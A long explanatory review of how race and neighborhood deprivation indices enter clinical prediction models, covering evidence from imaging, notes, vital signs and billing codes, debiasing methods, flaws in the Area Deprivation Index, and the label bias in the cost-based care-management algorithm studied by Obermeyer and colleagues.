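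Researchers have answered the question about prediction much more often than the one about dependence. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* describes a common assumption that a model encodes race, that the encoding biases its findings, and that the bias produces gaps between groups. The paper notes that there is less direct evidence that encoding leads to bias.

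### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to identify a patient's race from medical images. Radiologists had widely believed that nobody could tell race from an X-ray. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, and the models also worked on images from other hospitals.

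The researchers tested possible explanations for how the models predicted race from medical images and ruled most of them out. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the images reached 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Models given one ninth of an X-ray usually predicted race almost as well as those given the whole image, and a model still did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels.

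Later work has found some sources of the racial signal in X-rays, many of them related to how staff take the picture. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, review studies showing that the patient's position contributes a lot and that a count of light and dark pixels alone is enough to identify race. *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a method for describing in words how two sets of X-rays differ, also attributes race prediction largely to non-biological cues. Gichoya and colleagues had doubted that differences in imaging practice were the explanation, because two of their datasets each came from a single place with a presumably uniform process, but a single hospital still X-rays some patients standing and others in bed.

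Illness does not seem to be the whole explanation either. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding such signals, still detected race in models' internal features even among patients matched on diagnosis. The evidence was moderate, since on average only about three of ten detection methods agreed, excluding three that flagged everything.

The results are weaker for heart ultrasound. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could predict age and sex from echocardiogram videos at several institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and generalized poorly. The researchers concluded that the models were probably picking up other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large datasets.

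Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to predict race, but a model trained to detect disease retains much less information about it. When Sutariya and Petersen trained a new final layer to predict race from the internal features of a chest X-ray disease model, the AUC was 0.64, close to the 60% row of the table, where almost none of the gap remains. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients from a more general model trained on X-rays and their written reports. Three radiologists who looked at the same 480 X-rays did barely better than guessing.

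### Race in notes, measurements and billing codes

Nursing notes can reveal a patient's race even without explicit mentions of it. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) used notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients at one hospital in Boston and one in New York. They deleted terms such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", and from the New York notes they also deleted area codes, neighborhoods and hospital names that pointed to race. Models could still tell the two groups apart, with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

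Some of the words that predicted a patient's race were medical, such as "sickle", "asthma" and "hypertension". Words describing skin, such as "reddened", "pale" and "bruising", predicted that a patient was White, possibly because nurses miss these signs on darker skin, though the study could not establish that. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. In New York, the word "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73.

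The models could identify a patient's race from the redacted notes, but doctors could not do so reliably. Adam and colleagues showed ten of the notes to 42 physicians, who guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. When they said they had "some idea", they were right 40% of the time. A doctor who reads a note alongside a model's prediction is therefore unlikely to notice that the note contains clues to the patient's race.

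Vital signs also contain information about race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) predicted race using only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation from American intensive care units. They matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients of the same sex and similar age, diagnosis and severity of illness, and achieved an AUC of 0.74. Much of the information came from pulse oximeters, which are less accurate on darker skin. Models that used pulse oximeter readings reached an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 for models that used oxygen readings from an artery. Measuring blood pressure with an arm cuff or inside an artery made almost no difference (0.64 and 0.63).

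Here a better instrument would improve the measurement and remove some of the racial information from the data. That will not work for every laboratory value, since a blood result exists only if someone ordered the test. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, raise the concern that racial differences in ordering could bias models trained on the results. In the intensive care study, how often staff measured vital signs predicted race only weakly (AUC 0.57), but staff there measure them routinely for everyone.

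Billing codes are stronger proxies for race. Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018), in *RIDDLE*, trained a neural network on age, sex and about 15,000 codes for diagnoses and procedures, from more than 1.5 million patients in Chicago and New York. The network classified patients as White, Black, Hispanic or other with an average AUC of 0.83. Sickle cell anemia was evidence that a patient was Black or Hispanic, and Lyme disease that a patient was White. They wanted to fill in missing race data for research, but a model trained to predict heart failure from the same codes would have the same information.

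### Whether the predictions depend on race

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray models with different methods and settings. Among models that detect fluid around the lungs, those whose features encoded race more strongly tended to have larger gaps in missed diagnoses between Black and White patients (a correlation of 0.71). They conclude that imaging models take demographic shortcuts, but acknowledge that a model may encode demographic information without using it. The correlation doesn't show whether the models used race, because the same training settings could produce both the encoding and the gap.

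There is also evidence against models relying heavily on race. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Glocker and colleagues found that models trained to detect a single disease encoded race about as much as a baseline model trained on ordinary photographs. If learning to detect the disease had made the models rely on race, they should have encoded it more than the baseline did.

Adam and colleagues ran a cleaner test by simulating the outcome. They took real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients and randomly assigned half of the patients a condition that called for treatment. They then simulated doctors who treated eligible White patients more often than eligible Black ones, and trained a model on the redacted notes to predict who got treatment. Because the condition was assigned at random, only race could produce a racial gap in the model's recommendations.

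A 10-point gap in the simulated treatment led to a gap of about 3 points in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap to one of nearly 10. About a third of the bias remained after race was removed, a share between those in the table for proxies that are right 75% and 90% of the time. Because the simulated doctors were biased by design, the simulation shows how leakage works but not how often it does harm in hospitals.

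Researchers can test language models more directly by changing the race in a patient's record and leaving the rest alone. Several studies have found that this changes the predictions, according to Ahsan and Wallace's *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025). They examined two small open models, versions of Google's Gemma 2, with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which match recognizable topics. Only 4.3% of the hospital discharge summaries they used mentioned race, but a single feature distinguished Black patients from White ones with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It was active on the words "African American" and on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

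Ahsan and Wallace then turned this feature up while the models read 500 short accounts of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Turning up the corresponding feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger.

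These effects are probably larger than any that would occur in use. The researchers chose how far to turn the feature up partly by how often the model then answered "yes", and turning it up adds more than race because the feature also responds to cocaine and prison. But none of the models' explanations for their answers included race as a reason, so a doctor who relied on them would not learn that race had played a part.

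Nobody seems to have tested dependence as directly in foundation models for health records. Developers train these models on millions of patients' records without choosing an outcome to predict, then adapt them to particular tasks. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them on 14 tasks, using records from more than six million patients, but did not examine whether they encode race. The models probably do, given how much information about race Kim and colleagues recovered from billing codes.

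### Whether patients fare worse

If race-blind models did worse for some groups because they recovered race, doctors who cannot see race in an image might show smaller gaps. Yang, Liu and colleagues compared their general X-ray model with radiologists on 666 X-rays. The model matched or beat the radiologists overall, but its rates of missed findings differed more between groups than theirs did, including between Black and White patients. This is consistent with the model using race recovered from the images, but doesn't establish it. About one in twenty images in the source collection shows a Black patient, so the racial comparison probably rests on only a few dozen X-rays of Black patients.

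Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) studied the question much more broadly in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They took nine image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers) and trained one simple classifier per finding on each encoder, for 13 findings such as pneumonia and 117 models in total. They then compared racial groups within each of two American hospitals, so that differences between the hospitals would not be mistaken for differences between the groups.

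None of the 117 models showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital, meaning that they ranked sick above healthy patients about equally well in each group. But the models used one decision threshold for everyone, and at that threshold false alarm rates differed between racial groups. The difference was significant in 107 models at one hospital, with a median of 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, with a median of 6. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed findings, because their scores were generally lower.

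Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern in 299 more models, including some whose encoders they had trained on racially balanced data and some with an untrained encoder that had random settings. The main cause therefore cannot be what the encoder learned in training.

The weighted average may explain this pattern. If a finding is more common in one group and the images reveal race, the model also gives that group's healthy members higher scores. But a model with no leakage can produce the same pattern when signs of illness are more common in one group, and the study does not separate these explanations. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine each group's threshold before retraining a model, though setting separate thresholds would require using race again.

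Jeanselme and colleagues ranked foundation models for health records against conventional models on how evenly they performed across race, gender and level of care use. The foundation models did better, ranking on average between third and fourth out of seven, while the best conventional model ranked about sixth. The improvement was clearest across levels of care use, and race was often missing from the records, so the ranking provides little evidence about race in particular. When developers had few labeled examples, the leading foundation model was also less well calibrated than conventional models.

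### Attempts to strip race out

Developers can remove proxies for race as well as the race variable itself. A model can easily do without a patient's religion, but sickle cell disease is both a strong proxy for race and a serious illness that a doctor needs the model to consider. Removing proxies has little effect on accuracy only when they matter little for the prediction. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* tested this approach on a model that reads pathology reports to determine where a cancer started. Removing the features this model shared with one trained to predict race changed accuracy in the three largest racial groups by at most 1.1 percentage points. However, the two models had few features in common to begin with, so there was little information about race to remove.

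Developers can alter an image before giving it to the model. Sutariya and Petersen tried blacking out everything except the lungs and their surroundings (masking), cropping to a box around the lungs, and evening out the contrast. They trained models on X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from California.

| Method | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Average gap in disease AUC between racial groups |
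|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast adjustment | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Masking removed the most information about race but also reduced accuracy the most, and it did not narrow the gap between groups. Contrast adjustment removed no information about race and narrowed the gap slightly. Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which lowered the AUC for race with almost no loss of accuracy, but the gain is small. Cropping did not lower the AUC for race on new X-rays from the hospital where they had trained the models. The models were already fairly good before these changes because Sutariya and Petersen had trained them on randomly altered copies of the images. *Drop the shortcuts* had found that this technique makes race harder to detect and improves fairness.

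Developers can go further with adversarial training, in which they train a second network, the adversary, alongside the disease model to guess race from the disease model's internal features. They penalize the disease model whenever the adversary guesses well, so that training removes features that reveal race.

If adversarial training removed all information about race from the features, the predictions would have the same average in every group, so they would be wrong on average for at least one group whenever complication rates differ. In the earlier worked example, 400 of the 4,000 patients in group A and 150 of the 1,000 in group B had a complication. A model that gets the total right would predict an average of 11% for both groups, or 440 complications in group A and 110 in group B. This would happen even if blood pressure explained the whole difference between the groups, because the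 adversary would remove what blood pressure reveals about race from the features. For a similar reason, Ahsan and Wallace don't aim to remove all information about race, and only try to stop a model from relying on race where it is irrelevant to the task.

In practice, adversarial training removes race only partly. In experiments by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, it and related methods narrowed the gaps in error rates on data from the original hospital, with little loss of AUC. But among models that classify X-rays as normal or abnormal, those with more equal error rates across racial groups had less equal calibration (a correlation of −0.64). Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable. Fairer models also did worse on other measures of accuracy.

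The gains in fairness often failed to carry over to other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of finding and demographic trait, models that were fairer where they were trained tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. But models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. This is the best evidence for removing race, and it makes sense if what race stands for changes from place to place, as it did when British hospitals used an American race multiplier for kidney function.

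Ahsan and Wallace tried a narrower removal, switching off the feature linked to Black patients in their language models. When they asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Switching the feature off lowered the share to 46%, while instructing the model to avoid stereotypes instead lowered it to 64%. On more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from a real hospital record, switching the feature off did not reliably reduce bias.

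### Four cases in which the obvious removal fails

Abdalla and colleagues describe four ways race enters clinical AI: inputs that already contain a race correction, race as an explicit input, race inferred through proxies, and separate models for each race. They find that the intuitive fix fails to eliminate bias in any of them. David Jones, a co-author of the paper, also co-wrote the 2020 article, so the warning does not come from people who want to keep race correction. The problem is easy to see in cases from kidney care.

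Race is hardest to see in a model when it was used to calculate one of the inputs. In the earlier kidney example, the 2009 equation gave a Black man an eGFR of 21 and a White man with the same blood test result an eGFR of 18. A model trained on stored eGFR values therefore treats the Black man as slightly healthier, even if it has no race field. Removing race from such a model can make this worse, because the model can no longer learn that a Black patient's 21 means the same as a White patient's 18. Developers can recalculate the values if the hospital kept the creatinine results. If it kept only the eGFR, they need each patient's race to divide out the multiplier. Even after recalculation, the dates on which Black patients joined the transplant list still reflect the old equation, so a model trained to predict listing would learn from the resulting delays.

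Deleting an explicit race variable without changing the rest of the model can leave a large error, as with the kidney equation. Refitting the model without race corrects part of the error, but it also lets the model give more weight to any inputs that are proxies for race. The stronger those proxies are, the more of the error refitting removes, but the more information about race the model recovers.

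When race enters a model through proxies, removing the most obvious ones leaves the others in place. Adam and colleagues found this when they removed the 25 words that most strongly indicated each race. Each further deletion also risks removing information that matters for diagnosis.

Developers who have built separate models for each race can replace them with one model trained on everyone. The largest group then dominates the fit, which may be why the pooled model of kidney disease progression underestimated risk for Black patients. A pooled model with thousands of inputs may also recover race from them and behave partly like the separate models it replaced.

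Abdalla and colleagues call for solutions fitted to each case and developed with a wider range of people, and for models whose reasoning is easier to audit. An auditor has to change the inputs and compare the predictions, or compare results across groups. The auditor cannot rely on a model's written explanations, which never mentioned race in Ahsan and Wallace's experiments, or on a doctor's reading of the inputs, because physicians could hardly guess race from the redacted notes.

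## Address and neighborhood as inputs

In a segregated city an address is a proxy for race, so Adam and colleagues deleted mentions of neighborhoods from their New York nursing notes. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) traces that segregation to zoning laws, mortgage discrimination, real estate agents' practices and the way public housing developed, which together concentrated Black city residents in inferior housing and damaged their health.

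An address also gives information largely unrelated to race. Two patients of the same race who live five miles apart may breathe different air, have different shops nearby and have very different trips to a hospital. A developer may therefore reject race as an input but still want a measure of the neighborhood, or use race but not address.

Address can also identify a patient, which race almost never does. The Census Bureau publishes social statistics for areas as small as a block group, which has 600 to 3,000 people. In a block group of 1,000, only about six women share a year of birth, so a record that gives block group, sex, age and an uncommon diagnosis may identify one person. Franchi, Barreto and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Assessment of Measures of Area-Level Socio-Economic Status*, report from experience that holders of health data will often release ZIP codes but are reluctant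 to release anything more precise.

### The Chicago discharge model

Analysts at the University of Chicago's hospital planned to shorten stays by predicting which patients could go home earliest and giving them case managers to remove anything that might delay discharge. Adding ZIP codes to the clinical data made their model more accurate. But patients from poor or mostly Black neighborhoods tended to stay longer, so the plan would have assigned case managers mainly to richer, whiter and better-educated patients. Marshall Chin, a doctor at the hospital and one of Rajkomar's co-authors, describes the case in the University of Chicago's *How algorithms can create inequality in health care*.

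The analysts saw the problem and, by Chin's account, were horrified. They took it to the hospital's diversity and equity committee and began to advocate formal checks for such effects when building algorithms. Chin does not say whether they removed the ZIP code or how many patients would have lost help.

The ZIP code helped predict length of stay. The harm would have come from assigning case managers to the patients with the shortest predicted stays. If the hospital had assigned them to the patients with the longest predicted stays, the same ZIP code would have directed more help to poorer neighborhoods. Deleting it would have reduced the disparity but probably not removed it, since the clinical data may also have predicted longer stays for poorer patients.

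Chin suggests changing the threshold for each group so that case managers are shared out evenly. This makes sense when the prediction is a poor guide to who deserves help, as it was here. Rajkomar and colleagues call this approach equal allocation and warn that it may still not make the groups equally healthy.

### Building an index and attaching it to a record

A model that takes raw ZIP codes can learn anything that distinguishes one place from another, including who lives there, and it learns very little about places with few patients. Most developers who want to use address therefore choose a deprivation index, which puts every area on one scale.

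Gopal Singh created the Area Deprivation Index (ADI) in 2003 from 17 census indicators of income, education, employment and housing. Singh weighted the indicators using factor analysis, which finds what a set of related measures have in common. A team at the University of Wisconsin now publishes the most widely used version on the Neighborhood Atlas website. For each block group, the team adds up the weighted indicators and ranks the totals from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most deprived.

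To attach the index to a record, staff convert the patient's address into the 12-digit code of its block group and look up the percentile. No part of the score comes from the patient's own circumstances. *Parental Adverse Childhood Experiences and Health Care Use* used this method for families of children with sickle cell disease.

| | Social Deprivation Index (SDI) | Area Deprivation Index (ADI) | Townsend score |
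|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Robert Graham Center, United States | Singh's 2003 index, adapted at the University of Wisconsin | Britain, 1980s |
| Indicators | 7 | 17 | 4 (unemployment, overcrowding, no car, not owning a home) |
| Combination | Converts each indicator to a percentile, then weights and adds | Weights and adds raw values | Standardizes each indicator, then adds |
| Use in the heart calculators | Optional in PREVENT, by ZIP code | None | QRISK, by postcode |
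| Main weakness | A ZIP code averages over many neighborhoods | Home values and incomes swamp the rest | No direct measure of poverty |

The SDI's developers started with nine indicators, including the percentage of residents who are Black, but dropped that one because it was too weakly related to the pattern the indicators shared. Some other indices do include race. The Social Vulnerability Index, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, counts minority residents, so a developer who replaced a patient's race with that index would still be including race, at the neighborhood level.

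British area scores can be badly out of date. Horsfall and colleagues note that the largest suppliers of electronic records in the United Kingdom attach an area score that they last updated after the 2011 census, and that the 2024 version of QRISK uses it. A district that has grown much richer or poorer since then keeps its old score. Franchi and colleagues found that the Townsend score predicted health less well than the SDI in American data. This is weak evidence about Britain, because the Townsend score counts households without a car, and lacking a car may indicate something different about a household there.

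### How house prices took over the ADI

Singh's weights are meant for standardized indicators, where the national average is subtracted from each value and the result is divided by the standard deviation. This puts dollars and percentages on the same scale. The Neighborhood Atlas applies the weights to the raw numbers instead. In *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, Petterson (2023) rebuilt the index both ways to see how much this matters.

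Take a median home value of $96,800, a median income of $36,854 and a poverty rate of 21%, each at its own 85th percentile of deprivation. In the raw version, they contribute

- home value: −0.0688 × 96,800 = −6,660
- income: −0.0977 × 36,854 = −3,601
- poverty: 0.0977 × 0.21 = 0.02

Raising the poverty rate from zero to 100% would change the score as much as a $1.42 drop in median home value. On average, home value and income make up about 99% of the score. An index made from those two alone reproduces the published rankings almost perfectly, while a standardized version with all 17 indicators has a correlation of only 0.72 with the published rankings.

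The error makes poor neighborhoods in expensive cities look less deprived. On the published index, nearly all of Washington, DC, ranks among the least deprived 30 percent of the country. The University at Albany's *Study Suggests Common Tool for Measuring Socioeconomic Disparities May be Flawed* describes parts of downstate New York with high poverty and low education that score as well-off because homes there are expensive. Since 2023, Medicare has made larger advance payments to some groups of doctors and hospitals if more of their patients live in block groups that score at or above the 85th percentile. Petterson cites an analysis in which no block group in Washington, and almost none in New York City, reached that level. The payments also count patients enrolled in Medicaid or a low-income drug subsidy, including some poor people the index misses.

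The Atlas team replied to its critics in 2023 that nearly 1,000 peer-reviewed articles supported the index. But home values also predict health, so a link between the index and illness does not show that the index measures what its makers intended. Petterson works at the center that publishes the rival SDI, which is a reason to look for other evidence. In tests by Franchi and colleagues, a standardized ADI predicted health about as well as the SDI, and the unstandardized ADI did worse.

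Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026), in *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, built a corrected index with current data and weights, which differed from the published index by at least 20 points in 26% of block groups. The published index overstated deprivation in rural areas by about five points on average. In cities it was about right on average but had large errors in both directions. The effect of these errors is modest for most uses, since the two indices were within 20 points of each other in more than three-quarters of the census tracts studied and predicted life expectancy about equally well there. In tracts where they differed by 40 points or more, which have about 13 million residents, the corrected index explained about six percentage points more of the variation in life expectancy.

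A clinical model that uses the published ADI would be wrong mainly for particular people, such as a poor tenant in an expensive city, whose low deprivation score would lower the risk estimate. Updates to the index also cause problems. When the Atlas released a new version in July 2023, the percentile changed for 89% of block groups, and by ten points or more for about a fifth of them. A hospital that loaded the new file without refitting its model would have changed patients' estimates even though nothing about the patients had changed.

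### From ZIP code to block group to patient

ZIP codes were designed for mail delivery, and the Census Bureau publishes statistics for areas that approximate them. *ZIP Code and ZIP Code Tabulation Area Linkage* reports that 15% of those areas contain ZIP codes that do not match directly, so a simple join of the two lists drops some patients from the data. The Center for Health Disparities Research's *About the Neighborhood Atlas® and Area Deprivation Index (ADI)* warns against linking the index to five-digit ZIP codes because it has been validated only for block groups.

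A simple example shows how much accuracy is lost by using a larger area. Suppose an illness affects 12% of poor people and 6% of everyone else, wherever they live. A ZIP code has a poverty rate of 20%, but half its residents live in block groups where the rate is 35% and half in block groups where it is 5%. The table gives the estimates for two neighbors in one of the poorer block groups.

| What the model knows | Estimate for a poor patient | Estimate for a better-off neighbor |
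|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate of the ZIP code | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Poverty rate of the block group | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| The patient's own poverty | 12.0% | 6.0% |

Using block groups instead of ZIP codes closes less than a fifth of the poor patient's shortfall and makes the neighbor's estimate less accurate. Most of the information is lost in averaging over the people within a block group. Treating an area's average as if it described each resident is called the ecological fallacy. Smaller areas help more than they do here if the neighborhood itself causes illness, for instance through pollution.

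Estimates for small areas are also noisy, because the census survey reaches few households in each. In the block groups with the fewest homeowners, the margin of error around the median home value averages more than $105,000. This may be why Franchi and colleagues found that ZIP codes predicted health reasonably well. When tract data are available, they prefer census tracts, which usually have 1,200 to 8,000 people.

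### Whether an index can stand in for race

The race-free PREVENT equations, with their optional SDI, are the most prominent test. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* found that adding the index lowered ten-year risk scores only among patients who were not Black. This narrowed the gap that the new equations had created, but Black patients still had the largest relative fall in estimated risk, and the gap grew at a lower statin threshold. The study measured who qualified for treatment. The older equations overestimated risk in every group, so a large fall is not necessarily a mistake.

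The evidence from breast cancer is more favorable to substitution. *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study* compared three models on volunteers in All of Us, an American research program. The first used clinical factors with race and ethnicity, the second added neighborhood indicators, and the third replaced race and ethnicity with neighborhood indicators. Calibration was similar in all three, and the second had the smallest average error in most comparisons. Because the researchers selected people with and without cancer instead of following a whole population, they could compare the models but not check whether the predicted risks were right.

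In other patients, race still adds information. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* followed a very sick group, in which 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. The researchers estimate that deleting race would lower the prediction for a Black patient at average risk by about three percentage points, so the model's other inputs must account for most of the 15-point gap. They kept race and argued against replacing it with an area index because of the ecological fallacy.

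A deprivation index is also a poor substitute when a group's health is better than its poverty would suggest. Franchi and colleagues note that Hispanic and Asian Americans have lower death rates than White Americans of the same age. For a Hispanic patient in a poor neighborhood, the index could wrongly raise the estimated risk of death.

Information about the patient's own circumstances does better, at least in research data. Horsfall and colleagues cite a study of 48,170 people in a national health survey, in which premature death was 60% more common among Black participants than White ones. The difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for income, food security, education and other social factors. This is the strongest evidence here that race stands in for social conditions, but accounting for a gap in death rates is a different task from calibrating a clinical model.

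*Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* tested additions to the older heart-risk equations using the C-index, which is roughly the chance that a model ranks two patients in the right order. Adding a neighborhood index alone improved the C-index only in Black men, by 0.022, and the interval around that estimate nearly reached zero. Adding medical and social factors together improved it in every group, with gains ranging from 0.027 in White men to 0.068 in Black men, but these gains cannot be credited to the social factors alone. Okwei (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, describes an opioid overdose model for 237,259 people on Medicaid that improved only modestly with data from social services and the criminal justice system.

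Hospitals rarely have good data on individual patients, and the gaps are often largest for disadvantaged patients. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review, describes an asthma study in which 41% of the poorest children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of better-off children, and the models made more errors for the poorest. In another study, social profiles computed from health records worked poorly for Hispanic and non-White patients. By contrast, a hospital can look up a neighborhood index for anyone with a fixed address.

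### Dropping address, using an index, or keeping it outside the model

Whether a neighborhood input helps poorer patients depends on what the model predicts and who gets help as a result.

| Prediction | Who gets help | Effect of living in a deprived area |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay, as in Chicago | Patients likely to leave soonest | Lower priority |
| Length of stay | Patients likely to stay longest | Higher priority |
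| Heart attack risk, as in QRISK | Patients above a risk threshold | More likely to qualify |
| None (Medicare's advance payments) | Practices whose patients live in high-index areas | Larger payment, unless high home values hide the deprivation |

Dropping address is the safest choice for privacy, and it suits models like the first in the table, where address improves the prediction by reflecting obstacles that the hospital should remove. But the model also loses any information the address gave about pollution, distance or poverty. In a heart-risk model, this would mostly affect people in poor areas, whose risk would be underestimated.

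A neighborhood index is a suitable input to the model when a higher estimate leads to more care. The hospital needs only the patient's address, and patients of every race in the same area get the same adjustment. The hospital should use a standardized index and refit the model whenever the index changes. Storing only the percentile can reduce the privacy risk, because more than 2,000 block groups nationwide share each percentile, though far fewer of them will be near any one hospital. But the hospital then cannot look up a corrected index for its old records.

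A hospital can also keep address out of the model and use it to check the results. This works even without a record of patients' race, and it can reveal failures that a comparison by race would miss. Few researchers do this. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* reviewed 121 studies and found only eight that reported fully on equity. One of those, by Colacci and colleagues, compared sensitivity by neighborhood income level, neighborhood racial makeup and homelessness, among other characteristics. *KAISEN* notes that audits seldom cover income, education, access to care, neighborhood and social support together.

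The last option is for a model to estimate illness without address, then use the index to decide where to send outreach workers or extra money. This keeps the medical estimate separate from the decision about fairness, so anyone who disagrees with the allocation can see the rule and challenge it. But if the index is wrong, help goes to the wrong places, and no other data reduces the error. The University of Michigan's *Public health resources* describes city tracts, many of them probably gentrifying, where rents and home prices are high and many residents are poor. The ADI rated some of these tracts as having little deprivation, so a health department that relied on it could move resources away from them.

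## Whether the data record illness or past care

Health records, like deprivation indexes that use home prices to measure poverty, can mislead a model. They include only the illness that somebody tested for, treated or wrote down. If two patients have the same diagnoses on file but one sees a doctor half as often, the one with fewer visits is probably sicker, since it takes more illness to build up the same record in fewer visits. But that patient will probably cost less next year, because people who seldom see a doctor run up smaller bills.

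If one racial group has had less access to care, race helps predict how much illness the records miss. Adding race to a model that predicts deaths would then raise its estimates for that group, while adding it to a model that predicts spending would lower them. Adding race can correct the estimate when an input understates illness in one group (input bias), but can make it worse when the outcome label understates it (label bias).

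### The algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case of label bias comes from a race-blind model. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs, to predict a patient's costs the following year. The study hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for enrollment, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

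The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all of them insured.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, but it badly underestimated how ill Black patients were. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and blood sugar than White patients. The algorithm made this error because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Insurance cannot account for these differences, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles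 such as transport and time off work, as well as distrust and unequal treatment.

Adding race to this algorithm would have done little. It already predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Care for Black patients cost slightly more than care for White patients with the same score, so a race term would have raised Black patients' scores by a few percent at most.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the algorithm had passed over. It replaced healthier White patients above the enrollment cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The often-quoted 46.5% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance.

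A second experiment shows what a developer could achieve by changing only the label. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, all without race, but each on a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Outcome label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs they account for | Share of all active chronic conditions they account for |
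|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, and the selected group had more illness but less future spending. Even the best label misses chronic conditions that no one has diagnosed.

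Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band of scores would have made it 26.9%.

### After the 2019 study

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped a later version of the product would use such a label.

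Within days of publication, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business made the algorithm. They named the product as Impact Pro and told the company either to show that it did not discriminate or to stop using it (FOX 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). UnitedHealth defended the product (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019).

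Cost is still a common label. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a 2024 study of Medicaid patients, predicts spending and checks for racial bias by comparing predicted with observed cost in each group. The 2019 algorithm would have done well on that check, which suits budgeting but not deciding who needs help.

Other researchers have looked for ways to spot a bad label early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a score for how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the score differed by 0.47 between Black and White patients when the label was total cost, and the difference disappeared when the label was chronic conditions. But among lower-risk patients the score differed between the groups whichever label the researchers used, so a difference in the score does not prove that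 a label is bad.

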